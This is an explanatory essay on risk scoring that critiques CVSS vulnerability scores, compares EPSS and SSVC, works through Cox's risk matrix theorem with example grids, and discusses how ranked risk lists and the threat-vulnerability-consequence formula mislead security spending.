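Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 count as "medium", so this flaw is medium. Raising the number for "adjacent network" from 0.62 to 0.75 keeps it between the numbers for local and network access, so the order of the categories doesn't change. But the exploitability rises to 1.09, the total to 6.96, and the score to 7.0, which is "high".

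Adding impact to exploitability also shrinks the effect of large differences in exploitability. The exploitability figure ranges from 0.12, for a flaw that needs physical access, careful preparation, administrator rights and a cooperative user, to 3.89, for one that anyone on the internet can use at will. The highest figure is 32 times the lowest, but if the impact is total in both cases, the scores are 6.0 and 9.8. A formula for expected loss would multiply the two parts, so an attack 32 times less likely would have an expected loss 32 times smaller. The exploitability figure isn't a probability, though, and FIRST doesn't present the result as an expected loss. Its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) describes the base score as a measure of severity, not risk.

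### The objections, and a test of the equation

Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2021) objected in *Time to Change the CVSS?* that the equation converts ordered categories into numbers with ratios. They compared the result to claiming that "faster + fastest = 6". As Mell and colleagues summarise the argument, FIRST's specification doesn't justify the conversion or the particular numbers, such as 0.62 for "adjacent". The numbers also create relationships between unrelated things, such as loss of confidentiality and attack complexity.

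The odd constants in the CVSS equation come from curve fitting. Between 2014 and 2015, members of the CVSS working group at FIRST described a set of real vulnerabilities in terms of the categories and gave each a severity level. They then hired mathematicians to find an equation that would put each vulnerability in the score range for its level. No equation fitted perfectly, so the specification allows a deviation of 0.5 points. Nobody claims that the constants measure anything separately.

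Jonathan Spring co-wrote both the 2021 critique and the NIST report, which tested how well CVSS scores fit expert judgment. Twelve experts from the working group compared pairs of the 66 category combinations that cover 90% of the vulnerabilities in the US national database. For each pair, they judged which combination was more severe and by how much, or whether the two were equal. The researchers merged these judgments by voting, then found the scores closest to CVSS that were consistent with the result. The CVSS scores differed from these by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most.

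Of the 66 combinations, 65 had the right severity label. The exception was the takeover by a neighbouring administrator, which CVSS scores at 6.8. The nearest scores consistent with the experts' judgments put it at 7.2, or "high".

Mell and colleagues agree with the critics that this kind of arithmetic is "invalid in most cases", but argue that it does no harm if people use the scores only to rank vulnerabilities. The equation then works as a black box, and only its output needs checking. This is a fair reply to the complaint that the formula has no theory behind it, because an equation fitted to experts' rankings can reproduce those rankings whatever its constants mean.

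This result is narrower than it may look. The experts belonged to the group that maintains CVSS, and the method searched for the consistent scores nearest to the existing ones, which favours the equation. No one has formally evaluated the remaining 2,430 applicable combinations. The test also takes each description of a vulnerability as given, although analysts disagree about which categories apply. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) found that 68% of 59 evaluators changed a severity rating when they repeated the task nine months later. Matching expert opinion on severity also doesn't show that the severe flaws are the ones attackers use.

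Art Manion, who also co-wrote the 2021 critique, argued in TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced* that one equation can't suit everyone. For the controller of a dangerous machine, a shutdown may be the worst possible failure, while a data leak would be tolerable. Under version 3.1, a flaw that lets anyone on the internet shut down a system scores 7.5, and so does one that lets them read all its data. CVSS has optional environmental metrics for adjusting a score to a particular setting, but the base score is the same for everyone. Manion also complained that many people mistake the score for a risk assessment.

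### Version 4.0 and its lookup table

CVSS version 4.0 relies much less on an equation. Including its threat and environmental metrics, it allows about 15 million combinations of categories, which FIRST sorts into 270 groups. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Assessment With SSVC* lists the six smaller ratings that determine the group. CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University, coordinates responses to vulnerabilities.

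| Rating | What puts a flaw at the top level | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Usable over the network, with no privileges and no user action | 3 |
| 2 | Low complexity and no special conditions | 2 |
| 3 | High loss of both confidentiality and integrity in the vulnerable system | 3 |
| 4 | A threat to safety through other systems | 3 |
| 5 | Reported attacks | 3 |
| 6 | High loss of a property that the organisation has marked as highly important | 2 |

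Multiplying the number of levels in each rating gives 324 combinations, but some can't occur. A flaw that causes no high loss in the vulnerable system can't reach the top level of rating 6, so ratings 3 and 6 together have five possible combinations instead of six. That leaves 3 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 270 combinations.

Experts ranked the groups by comparing them with one another. A lookup table then gives each group a score, and an algorithm adjusts it for the exact combination of categories. This answers much of the objection to version 3.1, because the experts rank whole descriptions before any numbers are assigned. But the procedure does not make the gap between 5 and 6 equal to the gap between 8 and 9, so averaging the scores of a hundred flaws is still doubtful. Someone who only needs to rank flaws can use the scores as they are.

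### Severity and actual attacks

A better test of a ranking for security teams is whether the flaws at the top are the ones that attackers exploit. Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci tested this in 2014 with a case-control study, the design that epidemiologists used to link smoking and lung cancer. They compared the CVSS scores of vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited with the scores of similar vulnerabilities. Choosing flaws to fix by high score alone did no better than choosing them at random. Evidence that a working exploit existed was a much better guide. The study predates CVSS version 3, so it tested an older equation. *CVSS: Ubiquitous and Broken* claims more broadly that the scores have no correlation with exploitation, and concludes that they can't describe severity, let alone risk. That conclusion goes too far, because a flaw can be severe even if nobody has exploited it.

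Part of the mismatch is by design, because the base score leaves out whether anyone is attacking the flaw. Version 4.0 can record this in its fifth rating, which distinguishes between reported attacks, a published demonstration of an exploit, and neither. A team that looks only at the base score doesn't use that information.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives each vulnerability a probability that someone will exploit it in the next 30 days. Ordinary arithmetic applies to probabilities, so a company with 200 unpatched flaws forecast at 1% each should expect attackers somewhere to exploit about two of them within the month. Nobody can do a similar calculation with 200 CVSS scores. People can also check EPSS forecasts against what happens. If attackers exploit far more than 1% of the flaws rated at 1%, the model underestimates the risk.

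Two invented flaws show how CVSS and EPSS can disagree. One, in a payroll system, has a CVSS score of 9.8 and an EPSS forecast of 0.2%. The other, in a web server, scores 7.5 with a forecast of 30%. An attack through the payroll flaw would cost the company $2 million, and one through the web server $400,000. Suppose the company has a 1% chance of being among the victims if attackers exploit either flaw. The expected losses over 30 days are then $40 for the payroll flaw and $1,200 for the web server, although the payroll flaw would be fixed first if the company ranked them by CVSS score.

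The 1% and the dollar figures had to come from another source, because EPSS forecasts exploitation anywhere and includes nothing about what a particular company stands to lose. Any such model also has to learn from detected attacks, so it probably underrates flaws that skilled attackers use quietly against a few targets. An analyst who treats a high forecast as a report of an attack when filling in CVSS's threat rating is confusing a prediction with an observation.

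### Keeping the categories without the arithmetic

CERT/CC's own method, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), keeps the categories but removes the calculation. An analyst answers a few questions about a vulnerability, each with a small set of possible answers, and a decision table gives the outcome for every combination of answers. The organisation can read the table line by line and change any line it disagrees with, which is difficult with an equation containing a 15th power.

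CERT/CC has built the severity labels of CVSS 4.0 as decision tables. The analyst works out six ratings from tables, and a further table turns them into "low", "medium", "high" or "critical" without computing a score. CERT/CC reports that the labels match those from the CVSS calculator and takes this as proof that prioritising doesn't need numerical scores. It had worried since version 3 that people set poor priorities because they misread the numbers. The demonstration is convincing for anyone who uses only the label, but identical labels can't show that decisions improve. The table also reproduces any mistake in the experts' ordering. CERT/CC presents SSVC as a complement to CVSS and hopes to use CVSS categories as inputs to more decision tables.

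Avoiding arithmetic doesn't remove the problems caused by the bands. Krisper applies the MIL-STD-882C matrix, which involves no multiplication, to an example of Cox's in which one fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably count as "frequent". The small spills are "negligible" and get a medium rating, while the weekly spill is "marginal" or worse and gets a high rating, even though the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week.

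## Colouring the matrix

The military grid puts the two fuel leaks in the wrong order without multiplying anything, so dropping the scores doesn't solve the problem. Someone still has to decide which cells are red, yellow and green, and many people who use a matrix look at little besides the colours. In his 2008 paper, Cox worked out how the cells must be coloured to agree with expected loss, at least at the extremes, and very few arrangements qualify.

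### Curves of equal risk

Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* sets out the argument step by step, starting with a plain square. The horizontal axis is impact, from 0 to 1, where 1 is the largest loss under consideration. The vertical axis is likelihood, also from 0 to 1. Risk is likelihood times impact, so it is the expected loss as a fraction of the largest loss.

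Many points on the square have the same risk. A likelihood of 0.6 with an impact of 0.2 gives a risk of 0.12, and so do 0.4 with 0.3 and 0.2 with 0.6. All the points with the same risk form a curve, a hyperbola, that falls from the upper left to the lower right. Each level of risk has its own curve, and the curves for larger risks lie further from the bottom left corner.

A matrix divides the square into rectangular cells, but the curves of equal risk slope, so they cross the cells' horizontal and vertical edges. Wherever an edge separates two colours, risks of exactly the same size get different colours on either side of it. This happens in every grid with more than one colour. Cox therefore proposed three weaker conditions, or axioms, that a matrix could meet: weak consistency, betweenness and consistent colouring.

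### Weak consistency

Weak consistency means that every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell. It places no condition on yellow cells. This is a modest requirement, since a matrix that doesn't separate its highest risk category from its lowest is of little use, but the two lemmas Cox derived from it rule out many grids.

By Cox's first lemma, a red cell can't share an edge with a green one. Suppose the middle cell of a 3×3 grid is green and the cell to its right is red. The midpoint of their shared edge has an impact of 0.67 and a likelihood of 0.5, so its risk is 0.33. The curve of points with a risk of 0.33 slopes down through that midpoint from the green cell into the red one, so points just above the curve in the green cell have larger risks than points just below it in the red cell. For example, a green point with an impact of 0.65 and a likelihood of 0.64 has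 a risk of 0.42, while a red point with an impact of 0.70 and a likelihood of 0.35 has a risk of 0.25. The same argument applies to any shared edge, because the curves slope downwards everywhere.

Under the second lemma, if the bottom left cell is green, no cell in the bottom row or left column can be red. Every cell in the bottom row includes likelihoods down to zero, and therefore risks down to zero, however large the impact. In a 3×3 grid, the bottom left cell contains a point with likelihood 0.3 and impact 0.3, a risk of 0.09, and the bottom right cell contains a point with likelihood 0.05 and impact 0.9, a risk of 0.045. If the bottom right cell were red, this red risk would be half the size of the green one. The same reasoning applies to the left column, where impact goes down to zero.

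A grid that meets weak consistency therefore needs at least three colours. In a two-colour grid, any path of adjacent cells from the green corner to a red cell would cross an edge directly from green to red.

### Betweenness and consistent colouring

Weak consistency allows a green cell and a red cell to touch at a corner. Betweenness requires any straight line that rises to the right from a green cell to a red one to pass through a cell of another colour, so a red cell can't touch the upper-right corner of a green one. This is meant to keep a small change in the estimates from turning a risk from green to red.

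No 2×2 grid can satisfy both axioms, because its green and red cells meet in the middle. The MIL-STD-882C matrix, as Krisper reproduces it, violates betweenness at three corners. For example, a "remote" and "marginal" hazard is "low", while an "occasional" and "critical" hazard, one category higher on each scale, is "high". Two hazards on either side of that corner could be almost identical.

Weak consistency and betweenness allow more than one 3×3 colouring, contrary to the claim in Eight to Late. For example, a grid with one green corner, one red corner and seven yellow cells satisfies both. Such a grid would be nearly useless, and consistent colouring excludes it.

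This third axiom applies the principle that equal risks should have equal colours, but only to red and green. A curve of equal risk counts as green if it passes through at least one green cell and no red ones, and as red if it passes through at least one red cell and no green ones. A cell should be green if it contains green curves but no red ones, and red if it contains red curves but no green ones. Yellow is for cells that contain both kinds of curve or that have to separate a green cell from a red one.

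### The theorem

Cox proved that a matrix satisfying all three axioms must have two features:

- Every cell in the left column and the bottom row is green.
- No cell in the second column from the left or the second row from the bottom is red.

On a 3×3 grid, one can check this cell by cell. Only the top right cell can be red, and its risks start at 0.44. The cells in the left column and bottom row contain green curves, because the curves for very small risks pass through all of them. Risks in these cells reach at most 0.33, so the cells contain no red curves and must be green. The second half of the theorem then follows from the first lemma, since every cell in the second row or column is in the green border or shares an edge with a green cell.

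The table shows the result, with the range of risks in each cell:

| Likelihood ↓ / Impact → | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | green, 0–0.33 | yellow, 0.22–0.67 | red, 0.44–1 |
| Medium | green, 0–0.22 | yellow, 0.11–0.44 | yellow, 0.22–0.67 |
| Low | green, 0–0.11 | green, 0–0.22 | green, 0–0.33 |

The middle cell contains no red curves either, but it touches the red cell at a corner, so betweenness makes it yellow.

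For a 4×4 grid, Eight to Late and Krisper both report that Cox's axioms permit only this colouring:

| Likelihood ↓ / Impact → | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | green | yellow | red | red |
| 3 | green | yellow | red | red |
| 2 | green | yellow | yellow | yellow |
| 1 | green | green | green | green |

A second 4×4 colouring also seems to satisfy the axioms as Eight to Late words them. It has green in the two lowest rows and the two left columns, red in the top right cell and yellow in the three cells next to it. Risks in the green cells go up to 0.5 and those in the red cell start at 0.56, so weak consistency holds. Two of the yellow cells contain risks from 0.375 to 0.75, which overlap both green and red, and the third touches the red cell at a corner. Cox's uniqueness result may depend on a stricter reading of consistent colouring. Krisper reports two possible colourings for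 5×5 grids.

The bottom right cell, for the least likely and most damaging events, must therefore be green, which is a problem for anyone worried about catastrophes. On the 3×3 grid, that cell includes a 32% chance of the largest possible loss, a risk of 0.32, while a yellow cell includes risks as small as 0.11.

A matrix can have the colour pattern the theorem requires and still violate weak consistency. The invented company's matrix has a green bottom row and left column, and no red in the second row or column. But a 0.9% chance of losing $90 million is green, with an expected loss of $810,000, while a 55% chance of losing $1.1 million is red, with an expected loss of only $605,000. The company's uneven bands are enough to cause this.

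### How many pairs the colours can order

Weak consistency guarantees the order of two risks only if one is red and the other is green. How often that happens depends on where risks fall. Suppose likelihood and impact are independent and every value from 0 to 1 is equally probable, so that a risk is equally likely to fall in any cell. On the 3×3 grid five of the nine cells are green and one is red. The chance that one of two random risks is green and the other red is 2 × 5/9 × 1/9 = 10/81, or about 12%. The same calculation for other grids gives:

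| Grid | Green cells | Yellow cells | Red cells | Pairs that colour orders with certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 (breaks betweenness) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2/16, or 13% |
| 3×3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 10/81, or 12% |
| 4×4, the reported colouring | 7 | 5 | 4 | 56/256, or 22% |
| 4×4, the second colouring | 12 | 3 | 1 | 24/256, or 9% |
| 5×5, the one Krisper shows | 17 | 5 | 3 | 102/625, or 16% |

Cox gives under 10% as an example for "typical" matrices, without specifying a grid size or distribution of risks in his paper's summary. Most of the shares above are somewhat higher but of the same order, and they depend heavily on the assumption that risks are evenly spread. If every risk on the 3×3 grid had a likelihood equal to 1 minus its impact, all of them would fall in the top left, middle and bottom right cells. None would be red, so the guaranteed share would be zero.

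These percentages measure what the colours guarantee, not how often they are right. Under the same even spread, the average risk on the 3×3 grid is 0.09 in the green cells, 0.36 in the yellow ones and 0.69 in the red one. The colours therefore usually rank two differently coloured risks correctly, but the matrix doesn't show which pairs are the exceptions. It gives no help in ranking two risks of the same colour.

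Some of the loss comes from looking only at colours. A cell's position gives more information. For example, every risk in the middle cell of the 3×3 grid is larger than every risk in the bottom left cell. The order is certain for 26 of the 81 pairs of cells in that grid (32%), and for 116 of the 256 pairs in the 4×4 grid (45%).

A risk rated yellow can also be higher than one rated red, as in the oil industry matrices that JPT criticises. Weak consistency allows this even on the permitted 3×3 grid. For example, an impact of 0.99 with a likelihood of 0.65 falls in a yellow cell and has a risk of 0.64, while an impact of 0.68 with a likelihood of 0.68 falls in a red cell and has a risk of only 0.46.

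### Rankings worse than chance

Cox's most serious claim is that a risk matrix can be worse than nothing, and he showed this with a 2×2 grid. The boundary between "low" and "high" on each axis is 0.5. A risk that is low on both axes rates "low", one that is high on both rates "high", and the rest rate "medium".

Now suppose that more severe events are always less frequent, so that frequency = 0.75 − severity. Severity can then be anything from 0 to 0.75:

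| Severity | Frequency | Rating | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.70 | medium | 0.035 |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | medium | 0.110 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | low | 0.135 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | low | 0.141 |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | low | 0.135 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | medium | 0.090 |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | medium | 0.035 |

The product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so the largest risks are in the middle of the line. Risk is above 0.125 when severity is between 0.25 and 0.5, which is exactly the range rated "low". Everywhere else on the line it is below 0.125, so every "medium" risk there is smaller than every "low" one.

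If severity is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.75, a third of the risks are "low" and two thirds "medium". Two random risks have different ratings 4/9 of the time, and the matrix ranks all of those pairs in the wrong order. If the user tosses a coin when the ratings are equal, they will pick the larger risk 28% of the time, compared with 50% if they tossed a coin for every pair.

The example depends more on the constant in its equation than accounts of it usually suggest. With a higher constant, so that frequency = 1.25 − severity, the correlation is just as strongly negative, but the matrix correctly ranks every pair of risks with different ratings. The middle of the line now runs through the "high" cell, where risks range from 0.375 to 0.39, and every "medium" risk is below 0.375. A negative correlation causes ranking errors when risks with moderate frequency and severity fall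 in the lowest cell and risks that are high on one scale and low on the other fall in higher cells. Whether this happens depends on where the risks lie relative to the category boundaries, which users can't see from the colours.

The matrix ranks risks much better when likelihood and impact are positively correlated. If the two were always equal, risks would lie along the rising diagonal of the 3×3 grid, and every green risk would be smaller than every yellow one, and every yellow one smaller than every red one. However, such risks are the easiest to rank without a matrix, because the more likely event is also the worse one.

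Probability and loss are likely to be negatively correlated in practice. Organisations work hardest to prevent disasters, so the disasters that remain on their lists tend to be rare. The invented company's four risks follow this pattern. Their rank correlation, which compares the order of the probabilities with the order of the losses on a scale from −1 to 1, is −0.8.

The two fuel leaks are another example. The larger leak is 160 times the size of the smaller one, but the smaller one happens 840 times as often. Because both frequencies fall in the top category, only the difference in size affects their ratings.

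### Infections from donated blood

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for real data with a negative correlation. They chose 12 infections that a blood transfusion can pass on, because Canada's public health agency had published estimates of how common each one was between 1987 and 1996. Nearly all the frequencies are for blood donors, but for Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, they had only a figure for the whole population, which probably overstates the risk.

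They judged severity themselves, using categories adapted from Britain's National Health Service, and gave each category a power of ten. A "very low" severity, needing little or no treatment, counts as 10, and a "very high" one, such as death, as 100,000. Multiplying the two columns gives the risk:

| Infection | Frequency | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein-Barr virus | 0.9 | 100 | 90 |
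| Cytomegalovirus | 0.4 | 100 | 40 |
| TT virus | 0.3 | 10 | 3 |
| HIV | 0.000001 | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| Hepatitis C | 0.000004 | 1,000 | 0.004 |
| Bacterial contamination | 0.000026 | 100 | 0.003 |

The rank correlation between frequency and severity across all 12 infections is −0.81, which is strong enough for a good test of Cox's claim. The researchers placed the infections on a matrix with six frequency categories, five severity categories and four colours. Risks in the green "low" category ranged from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold difference that confirmed Cox's criticism about range compression.

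The ranking itself was correct, since Epstein-Barr virus was yellow and its risk of 90 was larger than that of every green infection. To find a reversal, the researchers had to fit a curve to the 12 infections and use it to generate four artificial risks in a range of frequencies where they had no data. Two of these, 0.21 and 0.5, fell in yellow cells. The matrix therefore rated them above TT virus, which was green even though its risk was 3 in the data and 10 on the curve.

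This is weak evidence for rankings worse than chance. The curve rests on 12 points, and the two troublesome risks are at the upper limits of its 95% prediction intervals, far from its central estimates. The severity figures are judgments in steps of ten. They put Epstein-Barr virus 900 times above HIV, and a different view of how much worse HIV is would change both the matrix and the measure used to judge it. The study does show that a strong negative correlation in real data does not necessarily put the colours in the wrong order, even though it makes reversals possible.

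Vatanpour and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They describe the practical scope of the problem in their data as limited and oppose abandoning risk matrices altogether, because building one can start a useful discussion among staff. They advise considering whether frequency and severity are likely to be negatively correlated before using a matrix, and using the results to inform a decision but not to determine it. They offer no alternative for hazards about which nobody has prior knowledge.

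### What the theorem assumes

Eight to Late's *Visualising content and context using issue maps* (2009) points out that the theorem depends on unstated assumptions as well as the three axioms. The most obvious is that risk equals likelihood times impact. The first lemma holds more generally, for any measure of risk that rises with both likelihood and impact, because the curves of equal risk still slope downwards. The second lemma also requires risk to shrink to zero when either factor does. If risk were likelihood plus impact, the bottom right cell would contain no tiny risks, and on a large enough grid it could be red.

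Kent Wall of the US Naval Postgraduate School objects to the product for another reason. In *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (2011), he argues that likelihood and outcome don't determine a risk until someone says how much the decision maker minds each outcome. He illustrates this with a simulation of earthquake costs over 20 years, in which costs above a reference point feel like a loss to the decision maker. The simulated costs amount to a significant risk when the reference point is 20, but not when it is above about 27.8. Wall concludes that colours are meaningless unless the decision maker sets them. That is a little strong, since a safety team could ask about the decision maker's preferences before choosing the colours.

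Preferences can change how risks rank without invalidating the lemmas. In Wall's model, which comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the pain of a loss grows more slowly than the loss. With the exponent of 0.7 that he uses, a loss 1,000 times as large feels about 126 times as bad. Applying that exponent to the invented company's losses leaves the core design theft first and ransomware second, but moves phished accounts above the supplier leak. For a board that feared bankruptcy, the pain would grow faster than the loss. In either case, if the impact axis measures how bad each loss feels, risk is again the product of the two axes and both lemmas hold. But the category boundaries move, so bands that were equal in dollars are no longer equal, and the colourings above may not be the right ones.

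The theorem depends less on equal cells than on the lowest bands reaching down to zero, which logarithmic bands usually don't do. Suppose that on the tenfold grid where the invented company's risks were scored by adding ranks, scores up to 4 are green, 5 and 6 are yellow, and 7 or more are red. Green risks then have expected losses of at most $10,000 a year, and red ones at least $100,000, so weak consistency holds. Betweenness also holds, because crossing a corner adds only 2 to the score, which isn't enough to move a risk from green to red.

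On this grid the bottom right cell, with the lowest likelihood and the highest impact, scores 7 and is red. The theorem's requirement that rare catastrophes be green no longer applies, because the lowest likelihood band now starts at 0.01% instead of zero. The invented company's ransomware and core design theft are both red, and its two small risks are yellow. A one-in-a-million event is too unlikely to fit on the grid, and extending the lowest band to zero to include it would make the second lemma apply again.

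Even on this better grid, colouring discards much of the information in the scores. If risks fell evenly across the 24 cells, a pair would have one green and one red risk in 120 of 576 cases (21%). The scores would differ by two or more in 356 cases (62%), and a difference that large always means that the risk with the higher score is larger. A team that has designed logarithmic bands would do better to sort by the scores and leave the colours off.

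The remaining assumption is that each risk is a single point on the square. Glen Alleman, who works on crewed spaceflight, objected in the comments on Eight to Late's post that likelihood and impact are really probability distributions. The blog's author agreed, but replied that the theorem applies to analyses that define risk by a formula, and that people use a formula because the joint distribution is hard to find. Alleman's programme defines the five levels on each axis in specific engineering terms for each class of risk. If a matrix like that isn't meant to track likelihood times impact, Cox's axioms don't contradict it, but its colours also can't be evidence about expected loss.

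*Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) proposes a framework that lets weather forecasters use more of the distribution. The forecaster marks a likelihood for every severity category instead of picking one cell, and the worst colour among the marked cells becomes the warning. The categories are nested, so "moderate" means moderate or worse. Without nesting, a forecast with a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain would produce no warning on the paper's example grid, because each figure is under the 10% threshold, while a forecast with an 11% chance of moderate rain and nothing worse would produce a yellow warning. With nesting, the first forecast has a 27% chance of at least moderate rain and also gets at least a yellow warning.

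Taggart and Wilke require only that the warning level never falls as likelihood or severity rises; they don't define risk as a product. They still give the left column and bottom row the lowest level, for a practical reason. If a cell in the bottom row triggered a warning, the warning would never end, because severe weather is always at least "unlikely". The UK Met Office's published matrix has yellow cells in that row, but in practice its forecasters wait for some small positive likelihood before issuing a warning.

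## From ranking risks to spending money

A security team can't decide what to buy from a ranking of its risks alone, even if the ranking is perfect.

### What a ranked list leaves out

Suppose a company expects to lose $100,000 a year to theft by insiders, $90,000 to break-ins to its email system with stolen passwords, and $80,000 to break-ins to payroll with stolen passwords. Every fix costs the same, and the company can afford one. If it follows the ranking, it buys the fix for insider theft and saves $100,000 a year. But hardware login keys, which staff must plug in to sign in, would remove both password risks and save $170,000 a year.

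Ranking the fixes instead of the risks solves this case, but it can fail when the company buys more than one fix. The value of each fix then depends on what else the company buys, so a single score can't express it. Suppose the company can afford two fixes, and another product, which blocks logins from unfamiliar devices, would also remove both password risks. On their own, the keys and the blocking product would each save $170,000, and the insider fix would save $100,000. Buying the two top-ranked fixes would still save only $170,000, because both remove the same risks. Buying the keys and the insider fix would save $270,000.

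Safeguards also differ in cost. Theft of the core design is the invented company's largest risk, at $18 million a year. Suppose better protection for the design would cost $900,000 a year and lower the chance of theft from 0.9% to 0.87%, which saves $600,000. Suppose also that the better backups, which cut the chance of ransomware from 18% to 6% and save $1.08 million, cost $300,000. With a budget of $1 million, a team that starts at the top of the list buys the design protection and can't afford the backups.

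Ranking fixes by savings per dollar is the obvious remedy and usually helps, but it can fail when each fix takes up a large share of the budget. Suppose one fix costs $600,000 and saves $1.32 million, while two others cost $500,000 and save $1 million each. The first saves the most per dollar and is the best choice with a $600,000 budget, but with $1 million the best choice is the other two. The company should therefore drop the first fix if its budget grows to $1 million, but buying fixes in ranked order until the money runs out would still select it.

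*What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) describes another problem, which arises when fixes may not work. Suppose the company can buy two of three equally priced fixes. The first two rely on the same detection software, which has a 50% chance of working, and each saves $1 million if it does. The third uses a different method, with an independent 50% chance of working, and saves $900,000 if it does. Scoring each fix separately ranks the third last, but buying the first two leaves a 50% chance of saving nothing, compared with 25% for buying the first and third.

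The first two fixes still save more on average, $1 million against $950,000, because averages add up whether or not the fixes fail together. A company that cares only about expected loss should buy them, but a board that fears bankruptcy is better off diversifying. Cox's argument covers this kind of risk aversion, and he finds that scoring systems for homeland security, computer vulnerabilities and business risks ignore these correlations. He recommends comparing whole sets of measures, as investors compare portfolios.

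A ranking also doesn't show whether even the top risk is worth spending money to reduce. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* lists assessing relative instead of absolute risk among the errors of US officials. It concludes that the extra domestic security spending in the decade after the September 2001 attacks, over $1 trillion, was excessive.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

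Several methods for deciding which American infrastructure to protect from terrorists used the formula Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs, and consequence is the loss if it succeeds, so their product is the expected loss. *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) examined a framework that the Department of Homeland Security used for critical assets, then criticized the formula itself.

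One of Cox's objections is that the factors are correlated. Suppose half of a country's fuel depots are weakly guarded, and attackers can see which. Each weak depot has a 10% yearly chance of being attacked, and an attack would succeed 80% of the time. Nobody attacks the others, where an attack would succeed 20% of the time. An analyst who rates the depots as a group finds an average threat of 5% and an average vulnerability of 50%, which multiply to 2.5%. The true average chance of a successful attack is 4%. If every power station had a threat of 6% and a vulnerability of 50%, the formula would wrongly rank power stations (3%) above depots.

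The formula gives the right answer if vulnerability means the success rate at the depots attackers choose, which is 80%. But estimating vulnerability then requires knowing how attackers choose, so the problem can no longer be split into three separate estimates.

The risks from the formula also can't be added to get the total risk. If a hospital has two power lines and can run on either, losing one does no harm, so an analyst who rates the lines one at a time gives each a risk of zero, even though losing both could be a disaster. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) makes this point about whether an attack on a substation in the electricity grid would cause a blackout.

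### Attackers who switch routes

Unlike earthquakes, attackers can respond to stronger defenses at one target by moving to another, so threat isn't a fixed input to the formula.

Suppose there are two routes to one target. Attacks succeed 50% of the time by the first route and 20% by the second, so attackers use the first. The defender then cuts the first route's success rate to 10%. Attackers who can use either route switch to the second and succeed 20% of the time, so the risk falls by three fifths, rather than the four fifths calculated by assuming they keep using the first. Further spending on the first route would not reduce the risk.

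Cox's alternative is an optimisation with two levels. For each thing the defender could do, the analyst works out the attacker's best response, and then picks the option whose best response does the least harm. Suppose the defender can afford three upgrades, each of which halves the success rate on one route:

| Upgrades (first route, second route) | Success rate, first route | Success rate, second route | Predicted if attackers stay on the first route | Result if attackers choose |
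|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0 | 6.25% | 20% | 6.25% | 20% |
| 2, 1 | 12.5% | 10% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 1, 2 | 25% | 5% | 25% | 25% |
| 0, 3 | 50% | 2.5% | 50% | 50% |

Under the fixed-threat calculation, the best choice is to put all three upgrades on the first route. Once the attacker's choice is taken into account, it is better to put two there and one on another route, which gives the attacker a success rate of 12.5% instead of 20%.

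This assumes that attackers can use both routes and know roughly how well each is defended. A criminal with a single tool may give up or try another victim. Against a mixture of attackers, the true result will lie between the last two columns, and it will be closer to the last if the attackers are more capable.

### Attackers who know more than the defender

A ranking can also change what it is supposed to predict. In one of Brown and Cox's examples, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they are probably too hard. He therefore uses the third, so the two attacks the experts ranked most likely have a probability of zero.

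Brown and Cox's main example holds even if the defender keeps the ranking secret. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B 60%, and both sides know this. The attacker will try whichever is more likely to succeed, and a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one kind of attack to 100,000, or from both kinds to 200,000. Under the standard analysis, the defender spends all the money on protecting against B because it looks like the better choice for the attacker.

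Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 40% chance that he learns it won't, in which case he tries A. Defending only against B saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the defence saves 576,000. The same assumptions give the expected deaths for other cases:

| Defence | Attacker can't research either | Attacker can research B | Attacker can research both |
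|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| All on B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Split | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

If the defender doesn't know what the attacker can find out, Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. Here that is the split defence, but it doubles the expected deaths if the attacker turns out to have no way of doing research.

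Brown and Cox describe the third case as the lowest risk to the defender, since an attacker who learns that neither attack will work doesn't attack. This case has the fewest attacks but not the fewest deaths. An attacker who can't do research always attacks and succeeds 60% of the time, while one who can research both options attacks only 72% of the time but always succeeds.

Past data don't necessarily help either. Brown and Cox invent a record of attacks in which the defender sees only the bottom row:

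| Attackers | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

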